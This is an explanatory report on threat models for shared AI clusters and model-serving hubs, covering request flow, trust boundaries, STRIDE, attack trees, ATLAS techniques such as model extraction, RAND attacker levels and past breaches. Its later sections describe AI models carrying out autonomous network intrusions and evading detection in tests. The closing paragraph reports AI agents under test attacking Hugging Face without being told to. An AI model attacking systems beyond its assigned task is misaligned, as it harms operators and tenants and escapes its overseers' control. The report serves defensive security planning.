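# Threat models for shared AI compute clusters and model-serving hubs

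## Shared AI clusters, model-serving hubs and what a threat model is

A shared cluster is a large group of AI accelerators (specialised chips that train and run AI models) in one facility, used by several organisations or teams. A model-serving hub runs models for many customers and answers their requests over a network. The two are often combined, because a hub needs many accelerators and a cluster's owner earns money by letting others use it. A coding assistant and a hospital's transcription tool may depend on the same facility without either maker knowing, and a single break-in or power failure there can affect both.

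The operator runs the facility. The model owner holds the model, most importantly its weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The tenant is a customer who uses the facility or the model. One company can fill two of these roles, but each role has different interests. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which tenants want their data kept private, model owners want their weights safe from the other two parties, and operators have to defend the facility against code that their own tenants bring in. The draft also concludes that there are no established standards yet for the security of AI data centres, so anyone protecting one must still do much of the reasoning from scratch.

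### The path of a request

Suppose a customer's program asks a model to summarise a document. The program sends the text, called the prompt, to the hub's API (application programming interface, the agreed way for one program to call another), along with an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. Anyone who copies the key can spend the customer's money and, on some services, read stored files. The key is the first thing in this process worth stealing, and it is kept on the customer's own machines, which the operator does not control.

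The request arrives at the gateway, which authenticates and limits requests and routes them to models. Guo and Tomlinson also have it balance load, enforce rate limits, filter prompts and answers, and count tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each about four bytes of English. To do this, the gateway needs the means to check every customer's credentials, a record of each customer's limits and usage, and often a log of prompts and answers, which security staff and auditors may require.

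Even a log without any text is revealing. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a year of records from one shared platform, covering 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users. Each record holds an anonymised user number, the model, the machine instance that answered, the start and finish times and the token counts. Anyone who could link the user numbers to real names would see who used which model, when and how heavily.

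Next, a scheduler chooses which copy of the model will handle the request. A large service keeps many copies on separate groups of accelerators, and *Vesta* (2026) describes a front-end scheduler that sends each arriving request to one of them. A copy that has recently processed the same opening text, such as a long set of standing instructions, can skip that part of the work, so it may be a better choice than the copy with the shortest queue. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, most requests had either almost none or almost all of their text already processed. The scheduler holds waiting prompts and tenants' priorities and, in newer designs, information about which machine has recently processed which text.

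The inference server is the software that loads a trained model's weights onto accelerators and runs the model to answer requests, which is called inference. *LLM-Emu* (2026) places this software between the web interface and the low-level code that drives the chips, where it admits requests, manages memory and handles output. The server reads the whole prompt in a phase called prefill, then writes the answer one token at a time in a phase called decode. Each new token depends on everything before it, so the server stores intermediate results for each earlier token in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. "KV" stands for "key" and "value", the two kinds of result the cache saves.

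For a response of *T* tokens from a model with *L* layers and an internal width of *d* numbers, the cache grows in proportion to *T* × *L* × *d* (*LLMRunner*, 2026). *Vesta* reports that one request of 64,000 tokens takes 10 gigabytes of cache on a model called Hy3. That is roughly 150 kilobytes per token, compared with four bytes for the text itself. Because the server computes the cache from the prompt, a cautious operator treats it as a copy of the prompt. Production systems keep caches after sending the answer, in case the customer returns with the same text. Accelerator memory cannot hold them all, so the systems move some to ordinary memory and disks. Some operators run prefill and decode on different machines, in which case the cache also crosses the internal network.

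The accelerators hold weights and caches in the same memory. Someone with full control of the machine may be able to read both unless it uses confidential computing, which is hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated in use, even from the machine's operator. The new tokens then return to the customer through the inference server and the gateway, which may filter them, count them for billing and log them.

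The schedulers are part of the control plane, along with the administrative interfaces and management networks that configure the machines. Most of the control plane never handles a customer's request, but an intruder who controls it can replace the software on every component that does. A threat model should therefore include the control plane from the start.

The example hub is an invented site used here to illustrate scale. It is one of three equal sites and can generate 1,000,000 output tokens a second, with a normal load of 700,000. Nixon and colleagues report totals that average about 5,800 input tokens and 410 output tokens per request. If the example hub's customers behaved the same way, at normal load it would finish about 1,700 requests and process about 10 million tokens of other people's text every second. These figures are only illustrative, and the mix of long and short requests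 varies widely between models.

### What tenants share

"Shared" covers several arrangements, and the dangers differ between them.

A tenant can rent whole machines, known as bare metal. During the rental, the tenant controls the operating system and nobody else's work runs on the machines. Tenants still share the building, storage, network and control plane, and when a rental ends, somebody else gets the machine. Guo and Tomlinson warn that this full access makes it feasible to tamper with the firmware that starts a server, and such tampering can survive a complete disk wipe.

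Several tenants can also share one machine at the same time. The operator gives each tenant a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, or a container, which isolates a group of programs under a shared operating system. The operator may even divide a single accelerator among tenants. Software separates the tenants in these setups, and the obvious risks are that a tenant breaks through that separation or that a previous job leaves data behind in accelerator memory.

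Customers of a serving hub usually share one running model. Each customer controls only the input text and a few settings, and normally cannot run programs on the hub's machines, which removes many of an attacker's options. However, the inference server handles different customers' requests together in the same process. *Position* (2026), a position paper on serving systems, describes the effect as "coupling the fates of concurrent requests". For example, one customer's very long prompt can slow down another customer's short one. Some servers also let requests share blocks of KV cache. The inference server's bookkeeping is most of what keeps customers apart, and its designers were mainly trying to make the server fast.

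Real sites mix these forms. The platform studied by Nixon and colleagues served 3,922 public models, open to any user, and 5,252 private models that individual users had deployed for restricted access. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (Pan and Li, 2025) also covers "serverless" systems, which can run on shared hardware. One service can also be built on another. For example, a company may call a model through an API whose owner rents machines from a cloud provider. The company then depends on the defences of both organisations but has a contract only with the API's owner.

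### Why capacity and traffic concentrate

To generate a token, an accelerator must read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic that follows. Batching lets the server handle many requests together, so that one read serves them all. For example, if a model has 70 billion weights at two bytes each and uses all of them for every token, each pass over the weights reads 140 gigabytes. That pass yields one token for a single request, or 100 tokens for a batch of 100 requests, which works out to 1.4 gigabytes per token. The saving is limited because each added request has its own KV cache to store and read. Larger batches also make each customer wait longer for first results, according to documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

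The early servers wasted much of this advantage because they waited for every request in a batch to finish before admitting new ones. Orca, a 2022 research system, let requests join and leave after each token, which is now called continuous batching. vLLM, now a widely used open-source inference server, increased throughput further by managing cache memory better. Both techniques are now standard. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (Sisodia, 2026) records published gains of 36.9 times the throughput of an earlier system for Orca, and a further two to four times over previous servers for vLLM. These figures come from different test conditions, so they should not be multiplied together.

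The more simultaneous customers a service has, the more it gains from batching. A firm that sends a request every few seconds leaves a private accelerator idle most of the time and can never fill a batch, whereas a hub uses the gaps between one customer's requests to process another's. Databricks' *LLM Inference Performance Engineering Best Practices* makes this case for shared services. Databricks sells such services, but the argument follows from how batching works.

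Few organisations can finance AI computing on the largest scale or find the electricity for it, which encourages sharing. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate does not capture every chip, and it converts different chips into a common unit by their peak speed, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact share. Owners and users are often different companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. The power behind OpenAI's computing grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to the same page.

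Traffic has grown even faster. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) put direct customer use of Google's own models at more than 16 billion tokens a minute. By the third-quarter results, the figure was nearly 32 billion, according to a French news report, KultureGeek's *Alphabet : des résultats record au troisième trimestre 2026* (2026). Gateways concentrate traffic as well. OpenRouter, which sells access to hundreds of models through one account, handled 164 trillion tokens a week in late September 2026, against about half a trillion in January 2025, according to Walker's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (2026), which uses the company's own data. Almost every model on OpenRouter has several hosts, so customers may have an alternative if one host fails. If the gateway itself failed, all its customers would be cut off at once. Whether an operator should concentrate capacity or spread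 it depends on how much spare capacity the remaining sites have when one fails.

### What a threat model is

A threat model is a written answer to four questions about a system. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, begins with "What are we working on?", which a team often answers with a diagram of the system. The team then answers "What can go wrong?" by identifying threats to the system, decides how to respond to each one, and finally asks "Did we do a good job?"

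Shostack, who developed the wording between 2006 and 2014, kept it plain so that executives and engineers could answer the same questions. "Working on" limits the analysis to what a team can still change, whereas "building" would include everything that already exists. The third question allows for more than repairs, since a team can reduce a risk, remove its cause, transfer it to someone else or accept it. A record of what the team chose not to do, and why, is also a useful result. The fourth question covers both the quality of the analysis and whether the team made the fixes. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a joint statement by practitioners, softens it to "Did we do a good enough job?". Shostack grants that this helps beginners but thinks it distracts from the long run, where a team can check whether outside testers and incident reports turn up fewer problems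 than before.

A threat model differs from a list of vulnerabilities, which are flaws in particular components that an attacker could use, though people often confuse the two. In another invented case from the example hub, an automatic scanner lists a critical flaw in an image library on a test machine that has no connection to customers' data or to the systems that serve customers. Meanwhile, a team building a threat model draws the path of a request and notices that the gateway writes every tenant's prompts and answers into one log store, which any support engineer can open. The scanner doesn't detect this because no software is faulty, but one stolen password would expose the text of every customer.

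The team writes this down as a threat and decides to separate the logs by tenant, delete the text after a week and require a second person's approval before anyone reads it. It accepts that support will be slower. It then checks these controls by giving a tester an ordinary engineer's account and asking him to open a customer's log. The flaw in the image library goes into the normal queue for updates. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling* makes the same general point that teams starting from the architecture can work first on the systems that matter most, instead of chasing "random" findings from tests. The team still needs the list of flaws, since one in the gateway might open another way into the log store, but the list alone doesn't show which flaws matter most.

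For shared clusters and serving hubs, the answers to "What can go wrong?" fall under three harms. Theft is obtaining weights, or tenants' prompts and answers, without permission. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice, and nobody can recall a copy. Loss of service means that requests go unanswered or wait too long, whether from a power failure or an attacker flooding the hub with compute-heavy requests. Customers notice it within seconds. Compromise means that an attacker controls the systems that answer requests, and can read the traffic or change what the model does while the service appears to run normally. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research institute RAND, links altered weights to degraded performance and targeted attacks.

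An intruder who takes over the control plane could cause all three harms by copying the weights, altering the answers and finally switching the machines off. Listing them as separate threats is still useful because the remedies differ. A limit on egress, the data leaving the facility over the network, slows the copying but does nothing about altered answers or an outage. Spare capacity at another site helps only with the outage.

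## Drawing the system and listing what must be protected

A team answers Shostack's first question, "What are we working on?", by setting the scope of the model, drawing how data moves, marking where trust changes, listing what is worth protecting and writing down its assumptions. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises scheduling at least two hours for the meeting, because teams usually spend the first hour agreeing on how the system works. A team that runs out of time should split the system and model the parts separately.

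The drawing has to show the system as it runs. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns against relying on the simplified version in design documents. For a cluster, the team can check its drawing against the machine inventory and records of which machines exchange traffic.

### The example hub

The example hub is one of three equal invented sites, and all its numbers are illustrative. It holds 250 servers with eight accelerators each. The operator runs one closed model on 200 of the servers, meaning that the model's owner, a separate company, does not publish the weights. The operator rents the other 50 to tenants as whole servers.

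The model has one trillion parameters (weights) at 8 bits each, so one copy takes 1 terabyte (TB). The site has 200 model servers and a capacity of 1,000,000 output tokens a second, or 5,000 per server. Its normal load is 700,000 tokens a second, or 3,500 per server.

### Setting the scope

The draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which NIST numbers SP 800-239, offers a ready-made outline. It is an initial public draft from July 2026, and NIST took comments on it until September 25, so details may change. It divides the computing environment into four zones:

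- The access zone connects the site to the outside world. Users and administrators log in here, the gateway receives requests, and data transfer nodes move large datasets in and out.
- The computing zone contains the servers, their accelerators and the fast networks between them. All 250 of the example hub's servers belong here.
- The data storage zone holds datasets and stored models on several kinds of disk and storage service.
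- The management zone contains the schedulers and the tools for configuring, monitoring and auditing everything else.

The outline needs adjusting to the site. For example, Guo and Tomlinson note that a gateway may also run inside the computing zone to serve AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks). These agents' requests never cross the site's outer edge, so a drawing that shows only a gateway at the front would omit them.

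Guo and Tomlinson's draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative. It includes tampered hardware and dishonest insiders among its threats, but its four zones contain no delivery bay, repair contractor or hiring process where anyone could stop them. NIST (2026) held separate workshop sessions on facilities and supply chains in July.

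If the example hub's team adopted the same scope, it could miss an attacker who uses a maintenance contractor's account to switch off the cooling pumps. The servers would overheat and shut down even though no one had broken into a zone. The team could also miss a server that arrives with altered firmware, or a technician who leaves the building with a failed disk that still holds model files.

Microsoft suggests limiting the scope mainly to what a team is developing or directly connects to. Cooling meets that test, so it belongs in the drawing, at least as a box at the edge. If another company runs the building, the team should record what that company has promised and what would happen to the hub if the company broke those promises.

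### Drawing flows and trust boundaries

A data flow diagram shows people and outside systems, the processes that handle data, the stores that keep it, and arrows for the data moving between them. Microsoft recommends labelling each arrow with the type of data and the protocol that carries it. For a cluster, adding the normal volume is also useful. At four bytes a token, the example hub's answers total about 2.8 megabytes of text a second at normal load, and staff can compare unexpected outbound traffic with that figure.

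The team then marks the trust boundaries, the lines where the system must check any data or commands that cross. According to Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling*, every flow across a boundary needs checks on who sent it (authentication), whether they may send it (authorization) and whether its content is acceptable (validation).

Zones and trust boundaries don't always coincide. The example hub's rented servers and model servers are in the same zone, but tenants control the software on the rented servers and must not reach the model servers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of commercial model services, also draws a boundary between different customers' requests inside one inference server. It draws another within the prompt, separating the application developer's instructions, the user's input and material from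 outside sources such as web pages. Current models have no point at which to enforce the boundary within the prompt, because all three kinds of text arrive as tokens in one sequence. The team should still draw it and mark it as having no reliable check.

### Whose assets are they?

Tenants, model owners and operators would draw different trust boundaries on the same diagram, because each needs protection from the other two. Guo and Tomlinson call this the "Trust Dilemma" and cite NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* for it. *Confidential Computing for AI* points out that the operator's administrators could copy the weights or read tenants' data, and that the model owner could misuse or leak that data.

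Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but not during inference, which needs direct access to the inputs, outputs and weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains. NVIDIA, which sells the necessary hardware, proposes confidential computing to fill this gap, but tenants can't enable it on their own. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences and found that customers needed the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against that provider.

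A control that protects one party can expose another. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging queries and answers to detect people copying a model through repeated questions, which helps the model owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a data owner would want assurance that nobody saves or logs the data in a way that allows later access. An operator working alone might list the log as a control but not as an asset that needs protecting.

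The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the NIST draft treats security as all three parties' responsibility but emphasizes the operator's duties more. Tenants and model owners therefore still need their own lists of what must be protected.

An operator's list might start with capacity and control of the machines, while a model owner's might start with the weights. A tenant's would include its prompts and answers. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on shared infrastructure, also protects the caches and working memory that a program creates as it runs.

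Tenants also have an interest in receiving the model they paid for, which Zhou and colleagues call service integrity. They define it with two conditions for every request *x*:

- *D*(*S*(*x*), *M\**(*x*)) ≤ *ε*. Here *S*(*x*) is the probability distribution of answers from the actual service, and *M\**(*x*) is the distribution from the model in the contract. *D* measures the distance between them, and *ε* allows for harmless numerical differences between machines.
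- *c*(*S*, *x*) = *π*(*τ*(*x*)). The bill *c* must equal the published price *π* for the number of tokens *τ* that the service really used.

A customer can't check either condition by looking at individual answers. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit by Gao and colleagues, which found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models had different output distributions from Meta's released weights. The auditors could make that comparison because the weights are public. The example hub's customers have no public weights to compare against for a closed model, so they could only compare the model's current answers with its earlier ones.

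The table below combines the three parties' lists for the example hub. Like the site itself, it is an illustration.

| Asset | Where it is | Boundaries to check | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 TB a copy | Storage, model servers, backups | Storage to model servers; rented servers to model servers; operator's staff to model | Model owner |
| Prompts and answers | Gateway, model servers, logs | Customer to gateway; one customer's request to another's; staff to logs | API customers |
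| KV caches | Accelerator memory, ordinary memory, disks | One customer's request to another's; server to server | API customers |
| Renters' data, code and checkpoints | 50 rented servers, shared storage | Renter to operator; renter to renter; one rental to the next | Renters |
| API keys and administrators' credentials | Customers' machines, gateway, management zone | Customer to gateway; staff to management zone | Whoever owns the account, or everyone if it is an administrator's |
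| Capacity, 1,000,000 output tokens a second | Gateway, model servers, power and cooling | Customer to gateway; building systems to servers | Operator and API customers |
| Model identity and token counts | Gateway, model servers | Customer to operator | API customers |
| Control of the machines | Schedulers, management controllers, firmware | Management network to servers; supplier to site; link to the other two sites | All three parties |

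### Stating assumptions

Each boundary in the table depends on assumptions about who or what can be trusted. Microsoft gives examples such as "We assume that all authenticated users have benign intent", and asks teams to consider what would happen if an assumption were false. The assumption of benign intent would fail at the example hub, because someone could open an ordinary account just to copy the model.

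*Here is a GIFT* (2026) shows how changing the trust assumptions can alter a design. It describes two versions of a method for keeping users' data apart during inference. The basic version trusts the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that separates virtual machines), but not the inference server, which an attacker might redirect from one user's data to another's. A small monitor of 5,600 lines of code, running in its own virtual machine, enforces the separation. The second version no longer trusts the operating system or the hypervisor, because a cloud administrator might be collecting users' data, so it needs confidential computing as well.

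Researchers also disagree about physical access. *C8s* trusts the cloud company to host the hardware but not to run the hypervisor. *CloakLM* (2026) assumes that a model owner who rents accelerators gives up physical control of them while the same weights stay in their memory for long periods. Someone with access to the chips or their connections could therefore collect partial captures and assemble them into a full copy. A model owner using the example hub should state which assumption it accepts, since a defence that relies on trusted hosting may fail against someone with physical access.

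### Finding threats at the gateway

After finishing the drawing and the list, the team looks for threats at each boundary. Three common aids are STRIDE, attack trees and MITRE ATLAS. Applying each to the example hub's gateway shows how their results differ.

STRIDE is a checklist of six categories, which the team applies to every element of the diagram. At the gateway it might produce the following:

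| Category | Example at the gateway |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (a false identity) | Someone sends requests with a stolen API key |
| Tampering (unauthorized changes) | An intruder alters the routing rules and sends customers to a different model |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | A customer denies making expensive requests, and the operator has no reliable log |
| Information disclosure | A support engineer reads another company's prompts |
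| Denial of service | A flood of long requests delays everyone else's |
| Elevation of privilege | An ordinary customer's key opens an administrative function |

The checklist is quick and gives beginners broad coverage, but Microsoft cautions that it may miss design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" would reveal. For example, it is likely to miss the copying of a model through queries. The harm comes from the combined answers, and each request can come from a real customer with permission to receive the answer, so no single request looks like a disclosure to an unauthorized person.

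An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal and works backwards through the ways to reach it. Some branches are alternatives, and others need several conditions at once. For the goal of reading another customer's prompts, a short tree might look like this:

- Read the gateway's logs. This requires a support account **and** a log store that shows every tenant's text to that account.
- Use the customer's own key. This requires a stolen key **and** a service that lets the key's holder retrieve earlier text.
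- Take over the gateway. This requires an administrator's credentials **or** a flaw in the gateway's software.

The tree makes it easier to judge a proposed control. Separating the logs by tenant would block most of the first route but leave the other two open. However, a tree covers only the goal the team started with, so one about reading prompts won't reveal the risk of an outage. Trees also take time to build, so they are best kept for the most harmful outcomes.

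ATLAS is a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Several entries apply directly to the gateway. *AI Model Inference API Access* covers attackers with legitimate access to a model, the case STRIDE handles poorly. *Extract AI Model* describes collecting a model's answers to train an imitation, and *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* adds the leakage of private training data. *Denial of AI Service* includes floods of requests and inputs designed to waste computing power.

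The catalogue lists attacks that somebody has already described, so it doesn't include weaknesses specific to one system, such as the example hub's log store being open to every support engineer. It also changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project and a move to monthly releases. A team should note which release it used. The team can also use the catalogue's new maturity filter to separate established techniques from emerging ones.

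A sensible order for a hub is to run STRIDE across every boundary, check the result against ATLAS, and then draw attack trees for the few worst outcomes. For each threat, Microsoft recommends recording who would carry it out, what they would need beforehand, what they would do and who would be harmed.

### Common errors

A frequent mistake is to draw a single line around the site and trust everything inside it. At the example hub, tenants run their own code on 50 servers inside that line. Guo and Tomlinson recommend "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and program continuously, wherever the request comes from, because they reason that firewalls often fail against insiders and stolen credentials. On the drawing, arrows between internal machines therefore need the same three checks as arrows from the internet.

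Teams also forget backups and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved state from which a training job can resume after a failure. It contains the model's weights at that moment, and a renter training a model at the example hub may write many checkpoints to shared storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may expose weights that are well protected during inference.

The team should therefore count every copy of the weights instead of listing "the weights" once. Accelerator memory alone holds 200 copies if each of the 200 model servers has a complete one, or 100 if each copy is split across two servers. Keeping a complete copy on each server requires more than 125 gigabytes of memory per accelerator, because the KV cache also takes space. The count should also include stored originals, backups and any copies on the servers' own disks.

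A drawing that follows only customers' requests will also leave out the management controllers. A baseboard management controller is a small processor on a server's main board that lets administrators monitor and restart the machine remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system and can change startup settings and install firmware, so its flaws can undermine protections in the software that runs on the server. The example hub has 250 of these controllers, one on each server, all connected to the management zone through a separate network that no customer's request crosses.

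## Naming the attackers and rating what they can do

The protection each asset needs depends on who might attack it and how capable they are. Few hubs have the resources to defend every boundary against a national intelligence service, so the team needs a way to compare attackers.

### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) offers a scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The scale has five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and each definition gives a rough upper limit on an operation's resources. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study about protecting research methods, reprint the definitions unchanged:

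| Level | Staff and expertise | Time | Budget | Resources at the start | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited professional expertise in security | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority targets |
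| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, a state's power to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups |
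| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states value most |

The levels describe operations, so one organisation can appear at several levels. According to RAND, the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. An experienced hacker who sends the same attack to thousands of sites at random is operating at OC1. A hub therefore has to estimate how much effort an attacker would devote to attacking it.

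The budget covers a single operation and leaves out tools the attacker already has. RAND estimates, for example, that a browser exploit might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can reuse it for much less, so estimates of what a break-in would cost tend to understate the danger from states. RAND also pairs each attacker level with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to withstand it.

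### Why motive is a separate question

RAND combines funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure into one scale so that companies and governments can match stronger protection to stronger attackers. The definitions do not include motive. A control that keeps ten skilled intruders out of the management zone works equally well whether they want a ransom or the model weights. Motive matters for other decisions because it affects which assets attackers target, how often they try and what would make them give up. It can also change quickly, for example when a hub signs its first military customer.

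The separation isn't complete, because RAND's experts considered whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk when they rated the feasibility of 38 attack methods at each level. Each rating also applies to a single operation. If every attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if *p* were 2%, that chance would be 87% after 100 attempts. Many weak attackers can therefore pose more danger to a popular target than one strong attacker.

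### Who might attack a hub

The table below illustrates the scale by applying it to the example hub. The ratings for criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders and state services come directly from RAND's definitions. The other ratings are judgements.

| Attacker | What they want | Access at the start | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential thieves | API keys and accounts to use or sell | None until they find a key | OC1 to OC2 |
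| Extortionists | A ransom for restoring service or keeping tenants' data private | None, or a stolen account | OC2 to OC3 |
| Rival developers | The model's abilities, weights or training methods | An ordinary customer account | Up to OC3 |
| Malicious tenants | Other tenants' data, the weights or free capacity | A customer account or a rented server | OC1 to OC3 |
| Insiders | Money, revenge or relief from someone's threats | Staff credentials and knowledge of the site | OC3 |
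| State services | Weights, intelligence about tenants or the ability to disrupt service | None, or a recruited insider, a supplier or legal power over the site | OC4 to OC5 |

Rival developers may never need to break in, since they can try to copy a model through queries.

Insiders are rated at the same level as criminal groups, even though one employee has far less money and expertise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that robust protection against either takes a comparable investment, but the measures needed only partly overlap. A hub that is well defended against criminals may still be vulnerable to attack by its own staff. RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but increasingly agreed that insiders were a significant one.

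At a shared site, insiders can work for the operator, the model owner or a tenant, and contractors may have access too. States can recruit any of these people. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job, so an OC4 operation might look like the work of one dishonest technician.

Malicious tenants fit the scale less well. Under the definitions of OC1 to OC3, all attackers except insiders start with no access to the organisation. RAND wrote these definitions for AI companies protecting their own weights, but a shared cluster is built to let strangers run programs inside it. A renter at the example hub has a whole server from the first hour, while an outside group might need weeks to get the same access.

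The team can record each attacker's access next to their capability, for example "OC2, API customer" and "OC2, renter of a whole server". These two attackers have equal skill but face different boundaries. RAND encourages such adjustments when a particular threat doesn't match the general definition.

State services are the hardest attackers to assess. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy study that draws on 21 experts, names China and Russia as likely attackers, with theft and sabotage as possible aims. It notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or years. RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 attack methods likely to be feasible only at OC4 or OC5, but they disagreed much more about those levels than about the lower ones.

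Attackers' capabilities also depend on location. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy weights secretly, but it warns that protection will be much harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets on their own soil. An operator with sites in several countries may need a different rating for each.

### Known cases

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The best-documented break-in since then, at Hugging Face in July 2026, exposed internal data, credentials and code, but the published accounts don't report stolen weights.

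RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which an owner permanently lost control of the weights of one of the most capable models of its time. It cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Weights can leak without a break-in if someone who received the files legitimately passes them on.

Credential theft is better documented. Hugging Face is a hub where people publish models and datasets and run small AI applications called Spaces. In *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*, Gülen (2024) reported that the company had detected unauthorised access that year to the secrets members had stored for their Spaces. The company only suspected that intruders had read some of them. According to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*, the company revoked access tokens and notified the affected users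 but did not say how many there were.

The lack of known weight thefts is less reassuring when the thief is more likely to go undetected. Suppose a team starts with a probability *P* that a certain kind of thief has stolen a model, and such a theft would stay hidden with probability *h*. If there are no false reports, the probability of theft given that none has been reported is *Ph* / (*Ph* + 1 − *P*).

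For illustration, if the probability of theft before considering the lack of reports (*P*) were 20%, the effect of that lack would depend on the attacker. Thieves who would probably publish or sell the weights might have a 10% chance of going unreported (*h*), so the lack of reports would reduce the probability of theft to about 2%. For a state that wants to use a model quietly, *h* might be 90%, and the probability would fall only to about 18%.

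For states, *h* is probably high. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Victims may also stay silent. IAPS notes that most AI companies have no duty to report incidents, and that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. However, the files are large, which gives defenders a better chance of noticing a copy as it leaves. The public record is therefore fair evidence that thieves are not regularly publishing stolen frontier models, but it provides little evidence about whether states are stealing them secretly.

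### AI systems as attackers

Attackers can now hand part of their work to AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to measure how well models can do this work. A model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

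Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes could be partly luck.

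The ability is also spreading to models that anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes a later AISI comparison in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the 32 steps. GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which put open models roughly seven months behind on this test. AISI considers this estimate weaker evidence than its results on shorter tasks because it is based on fewer scenarios. An attacker who runs an open model privately doesn't have to get past a provider's monitoring or refusals.

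The simulated network is easier to attack than a defended site in several ways:

- The model starts with access to the network.
- Nobody is watching for intruders or trying to stop them.
- There are no defensive tools of the kind that real companies often install.
- The model loses nothing by setting off an alarm.

For these reasons, AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Bowley raised the same limitations in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026). According to the extract on bubbles.town, he also calculated that a human expert would do the job more reliably and, at the prices of the time, more cheaply.

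Starting inside the network is more realistic for a shared cluster than for an ordinary company, since renters at the example hub also start there. The lack of monitoring is a bigger difference from real conditions. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but only if the defenders don't notice the early failures and close the way in.

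Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' offensive abilities, judged this a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52% for evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

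### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real shared hub without being told to. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, and had removed some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. Some of the problems may have been impossible.

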